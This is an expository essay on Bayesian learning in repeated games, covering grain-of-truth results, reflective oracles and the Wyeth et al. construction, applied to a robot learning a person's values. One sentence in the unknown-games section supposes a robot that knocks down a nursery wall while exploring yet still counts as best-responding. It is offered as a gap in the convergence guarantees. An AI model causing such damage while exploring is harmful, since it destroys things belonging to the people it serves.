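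Kalai and Lehrer's example is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, say, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The class contains the strategies $g_0, g_1, g_2, \dots$ and $g_\infty$. A player using $g_t$ cooperates until round $t$ or until somebody defects, then defects forever. Against $g_{10}$, a patient player does best to defect from round 9, which is $g_9$. A player who is unsure of the other's $t$ cooperates until the risk of a defection is too high and then defects forever, which is also a strategy in the class. Two such players end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

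Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) point out in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that the example fails if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. A player who has defected might then want to cooperate again in case the other player cooperates in return, but no strategy in the class resumes cooperating unprompted. Leike and colleagues call this failure typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than whatever it models.

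### Why large classes seemed impossible

In matching pennies, many classes of strategies cannot contain both players' best responses. Suppose the best responses are deterministic and each player learns to predict every strategy in the class. If the class contained both best responses, the robot would eventually match the person almost every evening and the person would eventually avoid a match almost every evening, which is a contradiction.

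Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found a conflict of this kind in many repeated games. If the players' beliefs are diverse enough to meet a condition called neutrality, each player chooses a strategy that the opponent was certain would not be played. Nachbar (2005), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proved more generally that no beliefs can combine learnability, diversity and consistency in a large class of games. Roughly, learnability means that players can learn to predict the strategies in a given set. Diversity means that the set stays the same under simple changes such as swapping the names of the actions, and consistency means that it contains a nearly best response.

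Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every possible strategy. With this weaker requirement, rational learning is possible in an important class of games that includes coordination games. This matters for a helpful robot because it usually has more reason to coordinate with people than to outwit them.

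Foster and Young's impossibility result doesn't depend on the players' priors. It concerns players who don't know each other's payoffs, and a value learner is in the same situation. Suppose the person scores 1 for avoiding the robot in the hallway and $v$ for avoiding it in the kitchen. If the person expects the robot in the hallway with probability $p$, the expected score is $pv$ for choosing the kitchen and $1-p$ for choosing the hallway. A strictly rational person randomizes only if the two are exactly equal, which requires $v = (1-p)/p$, or exactly 1.5 when $p = 0.4$. By any given evening, only finitely many histories are possible, so the person could have reached only finitely many forecasts. If $v$ comes from a continuous distribution, the probability that it fits one of them exactly is zero. The person therefore never randomizes, and by the same reasoning neither does the robot, so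 they can't both be predicting well.

This version of the argument assumes that the players care only about the current evening. Foster and Young extend it to patient players by showing that good predictions would force both players to randomize for many rounds in a row, which again requires exact ties. Their theorem covers two-player games that are close to zero-sum and whose equilibria give every action positive probability. If small random amounts are added to the payoffs once before play begins, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict the other and play stays away from equilibrium, whatever learning rule the players use.

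The proof depends on players who always take the better action, however slight its advantage. Most value learners model people as noisily rational, which means they randomize even when one action is better, so the theorem doesn't directly cover that model. To avoid the theorem, the robot would have to choose noisily too, because a strict maximizer randomizes only when actions are tied. The players in *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* are only almost rational. They act on a hypothesis about their opponents, test it often against recent moves and replace it when it fails. The Alignment Forum essay *Fixed points in mortal population games* suggests infra-Bayesianism as another possible solution, since it lets a player have only a partial model of the others.

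### What a reflective oracle answers

Leike and colleagues kept exact Bayesian players and found a large class that works. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, completed the solution. (Leike and Taylor are authors of both papers.)

If two players each try to predict the other by running the other's program, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither simulation ever finishes. Wyeth and colleagues compare this to the scene in *The Princess Bride* where Vizzini tries to work out which of two cups is poisoned by reasoning about what his opponent expects him to think.

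Reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015, avoid the regress by answering questions about a program without running it. Each question is whether a program $T$, which may toss coins and consult the oracle itself, outputs 1 on input $x$ with probability greater than a fraction $p$. The oracle answers 1 if the probability is above $p$ and 0 if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, the oracle may answer at random. If $T$ has some chance of never giving an output, the oracle assigns that probability to the possible outputs, in the same way for every question about $T$.

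Random answers at the threshold prevent a contradiction. Consider a program that asks the oracle whether it outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 and then does the opposite. The same trick defeats every computable predictor. Suppose the oracle answers 1 with probability $q$, so the program outputs 1 with probability $1-q$. If $1-q$ were above 1/2, the oracle would always answer 1, making $1-q$ zero. If $1-q$ were below 1/2, the oracle would always answer 0, making $1-q$ one. The only consistent value is $q = 1/2$, which puts the program exactly at the threshold. If the threshold in the program's question were 0.3 instead, the oracle would have to answer 1 with probability 0.7.

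A player can also use the oracle to choose an action. Let $V(K)$ and $V(H)$ be the expected values of the kitchen and the hallway, on a scale from 0 to 1. The player writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(V(K) - V(H) + 1\big)$$

and asks whether this is above 1/2. With values of 0.6 and 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the answer is 1 and the player takes the kitchen. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, and either route is optimal. An ordinary program could calculate the two values ever more precisely but might never find out that they were equal. In matching pennies, the players randomize because of these ties, although neither of them sets out to be unpredictable.

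### A class that contains its own best responses

The class consists of every strategy that a probabilistic program with access to a given reflective oracle can compute. It includes all ordinary computable strategies, and one can list its members by listing programs. The players' beliefs must also be computable with the oracle, or the best responses to them might fall outside the class.

Suppose each strategy $\rho$ in the class has a positive weight $w_\rho$, for example a weight based on program length. Such weights may add up to less than 1, and, as with the universal prior, it may be impossible to approximate the resulting predictions from below. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a program that asks the oracle about itself. Let $\zeta$ be the strategy that results when the oracle fills in the program's missing probability. After a history $h$, the program chooses action $a$ with probability

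$$q(a \mid h) = \sum_\rho w_\rho\,\frac{\rho(h)}{\zeta(h)}\,\rho(a \mid h),$$

where $\rho(h)$ is the probability that $\rho$ gives to the player's past actions in $h$. The definition isn't circular, because $\zeta(h)$ depends only on earlier actions. The oracle can add probability but not remove any, so $\zeta(a \mid h)$ is at least $q(a \mid h)$. Multiplying both by $\zeta(h)$ gives

$$\zeta(ha) \;\ge\; \sum_\rho w_\rho\,\rho(ha) \;\ge\; w_\pi\,\pi(ha)$$

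for every strategy $\pi$ in the class. The mixture $\zeta$ therefore dominates every strategy in the class and is itself a member. A player who uses $\zeta$ as a forecast of the others has a best response in the class, and everyone else's $\zeta$ gives that response positive weight.

The class escapes Nachbar's result because it fails a further condition, purity, which Wyeth and colleagues include in their summary of the result. Purity requires that for every random strategy in the class, there is a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random one gives more than some fixed probability. The class fails this condition because it contains a strategy that, on evening $t$, asks the oracle what the $t$-th program on the list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy appears somewhere on the list, so on some evening it takes an action to which this strategy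 gives zero probability.

They reply to Foster and Young that the class is countable, so payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers. Computable payoffs have probability zero under any continuous distribution, so both theorems can be true. They add that the oracle influences the players' forecasts enough to make two actions exactly equal in value, which shows how much the solution relies on exact ties.

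### Convergence in known and unknown games

Bayesian players who forecast one another with $\zeta$ meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions if they all know which repeated game they are playing and its payoffs are computable. For any margin $\varepsilon$, their play almost surely comes to closely resemble an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, in which nobody could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing strategy, and stays that way. If the robot and the person care mostly about the current evening, each ends up taking the kitchen about half the time, and their forecasts are now correct as well. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes.

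A grain of truth isn't enough for players to learn to play well if they don't know the game. In an example by Leike and colleagues, two players of matching pennies choose between the kitchen and the hallway. Both have dogmatic priors, under which departing from a set routine probably leads to zero reward forever. The player who wants to match repeats kitchen, kitchen, hallway, and the other always chooses the kitchen. The second player wins only a third of the time. It could win every time by doing the opposite of the first, but it never tries because its prior makes leaving the routine look too risky. Neither player learns to play well, even though each one's prior includes the truth.

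The papers therefore switch to Thompson sampling for unknown games. Each player's hypotheses cover the whole environment, including any other players, though a player may not know at first that others exist. For any computable game and any $\varepsilon$, the probability that a given player's strategy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best response tends to 1. However, this guarantee compares strategies only from the current situation onwards, so a robot that has knocked down the nursery wall while exploring can still be playing a best response among the options that remain. Players also don't learn what would have happened in situations they never reached.

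Wyeth and colleagues correct the 2016 paper by Leike and colleagues on several points. Leike and colleagues had written that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem immediately applied, but they had defined only a class of environments, not the class of strategies that the theorem needs. Wyeth and colleagues construct that class and prove that the theorem's conditions hold. They also show that players don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, contrary to the 2016 paper. The original oracles handled only two symbols, while the new ones handle separate sets of actions and observations. Leike and colleagues also considered it unimportant for their Bayesian mixture that the weights of a simplicity prior don't add up to 1. This does matter for Thompson sampling, because a player who draws from such weights may never get a hypothesis. The new theorem therefore requires weights that add up to 1 and can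 be computed to any chosen accuracy with the oracle's help.

### Approximation with an unknown error

Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, as are a universal prior's predictions. This means that a program's guesses can converge to the oracle's answers, but there may never be a stage at which anyone knows how large the remaining error is. A program that computes the digits of $\pi$, by contrast, can guarantee that its first ten digits are final.

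Leike and colleagues describe a program that approximates such an oracle. It lists all possible questions and, at stage $k$, fills in a table of answers to the first $k$, with each probability rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. It runs the programs that the questions are about for $k$ steps to check the table for contradictions, then tries to extend the table to the next question. If no extension works, it changes earlier entries. Each stage has finitely many possible tables, so the program revises the table for that stage only finitely often, but it can't determine whether a revision was the last. There are about $10^{30}$ possible tables at stage 10, although the program needn't examine all of them.

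Both papers say that their solution can be approximated arbitrarily closely. That is true in the limit, but it gives little assurance about a computation that has to stop. A robot that searches for a fixed time and then acts is an ordinary computable learner, so the convergence theorems don't cover it and some computable person can again outguess it.

### One oracle for everyone

The proofs also assume that all players consult the same oracle. Reflective oracles can give different answers at ties and about programs that never produce an output, so they can make different strategies computable. If the person's strategy relies on one oracle and the robot's prior on another, the robot's class may not contain that strategy, which is the original grain-of-truth problem.

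Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical but see no easy way to justify it for real players. More speculatively, they suggest it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption is most natural for a single agent that predicts its own future choices, since that agent can use the same oracle for itself and its surroundings. Their paper applies the construction to a version of AIXI that predicts its own future choices instead of planning.

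The assumption can be weaker if only the robot's forecasts matter. Wyeth and colleagues prove that the class contains every ordinary computable strategy, whichever oracle one uses. So if human behavior is computable, a robot with any reflective oracle would give the person's actual strategy positive weight. But the person might be unable to compute a best response to such a robot, so the two wouldn't model each other as equals. The robot would also need an oracle that nobody can build.

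### From predicting people to serving them

Neither paper on reflective oracles discusses learning what people want, so applying their results to value learning is an extrapolation. With this construction, though, a value learner's prior no longer excludes people just because they adapt to the robot. For any computable reward function, the class contains the strategy of a person who wants that reward and best-responds to their beliefs about the robot.

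However, the prior weight is on the person's strategy, not their values. Wyeth and colleagues note that knowing another player's payoffs wouldn't be useful in their setting, because a player doesn't assume that the others act optimally. To infer a reward function from a strategy, the learner still has to know the planner, and if the planner is strategic, ordinary inference can be misleading.

Suppose $v = 3$, so the person cares three times as much about being alone in the kitchen as in the hallway. In equilibrium, each player's frequencies must keep the other indifferent between the two routes. The robot cares equally about both routes, so the person still takes each half the time, but the robot now waits in the kitchen on 75% of evenings. A learner that assumed noisy rationality would conclude from the person's even split that the person valued both routes equally. It could work out the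 correct ratio from its own frequencies, $0.75/0.25 = 3$, but only by assuming that the person is rational and forecasts the robot accurately.

An equilibrium can also be bad for the person. In this one, the person scores 0.75 per evening on average, but would score 3 every evening if the robot stayed in the hallway. The robot is best-responding to its own reward for company, and the theorems take that reward as given. Two players who defect forever in the prisoner's dilemma are also in equilibrium, although both would do better if they both cooperated.

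Giving the robot the person's reward function would remove the conflict, but equilibrium still wouldn't guarantee a good result. Suppose the person now wants help, and both score 2 for meeting in the kitchen, 1 for meeting in the hallway and 0 for missing each other. If both expect the hallway, neither gains by going to the kitchen alone. They could meet in the hallway every evening, predict each other perfectly and never get the outcome both prefer.
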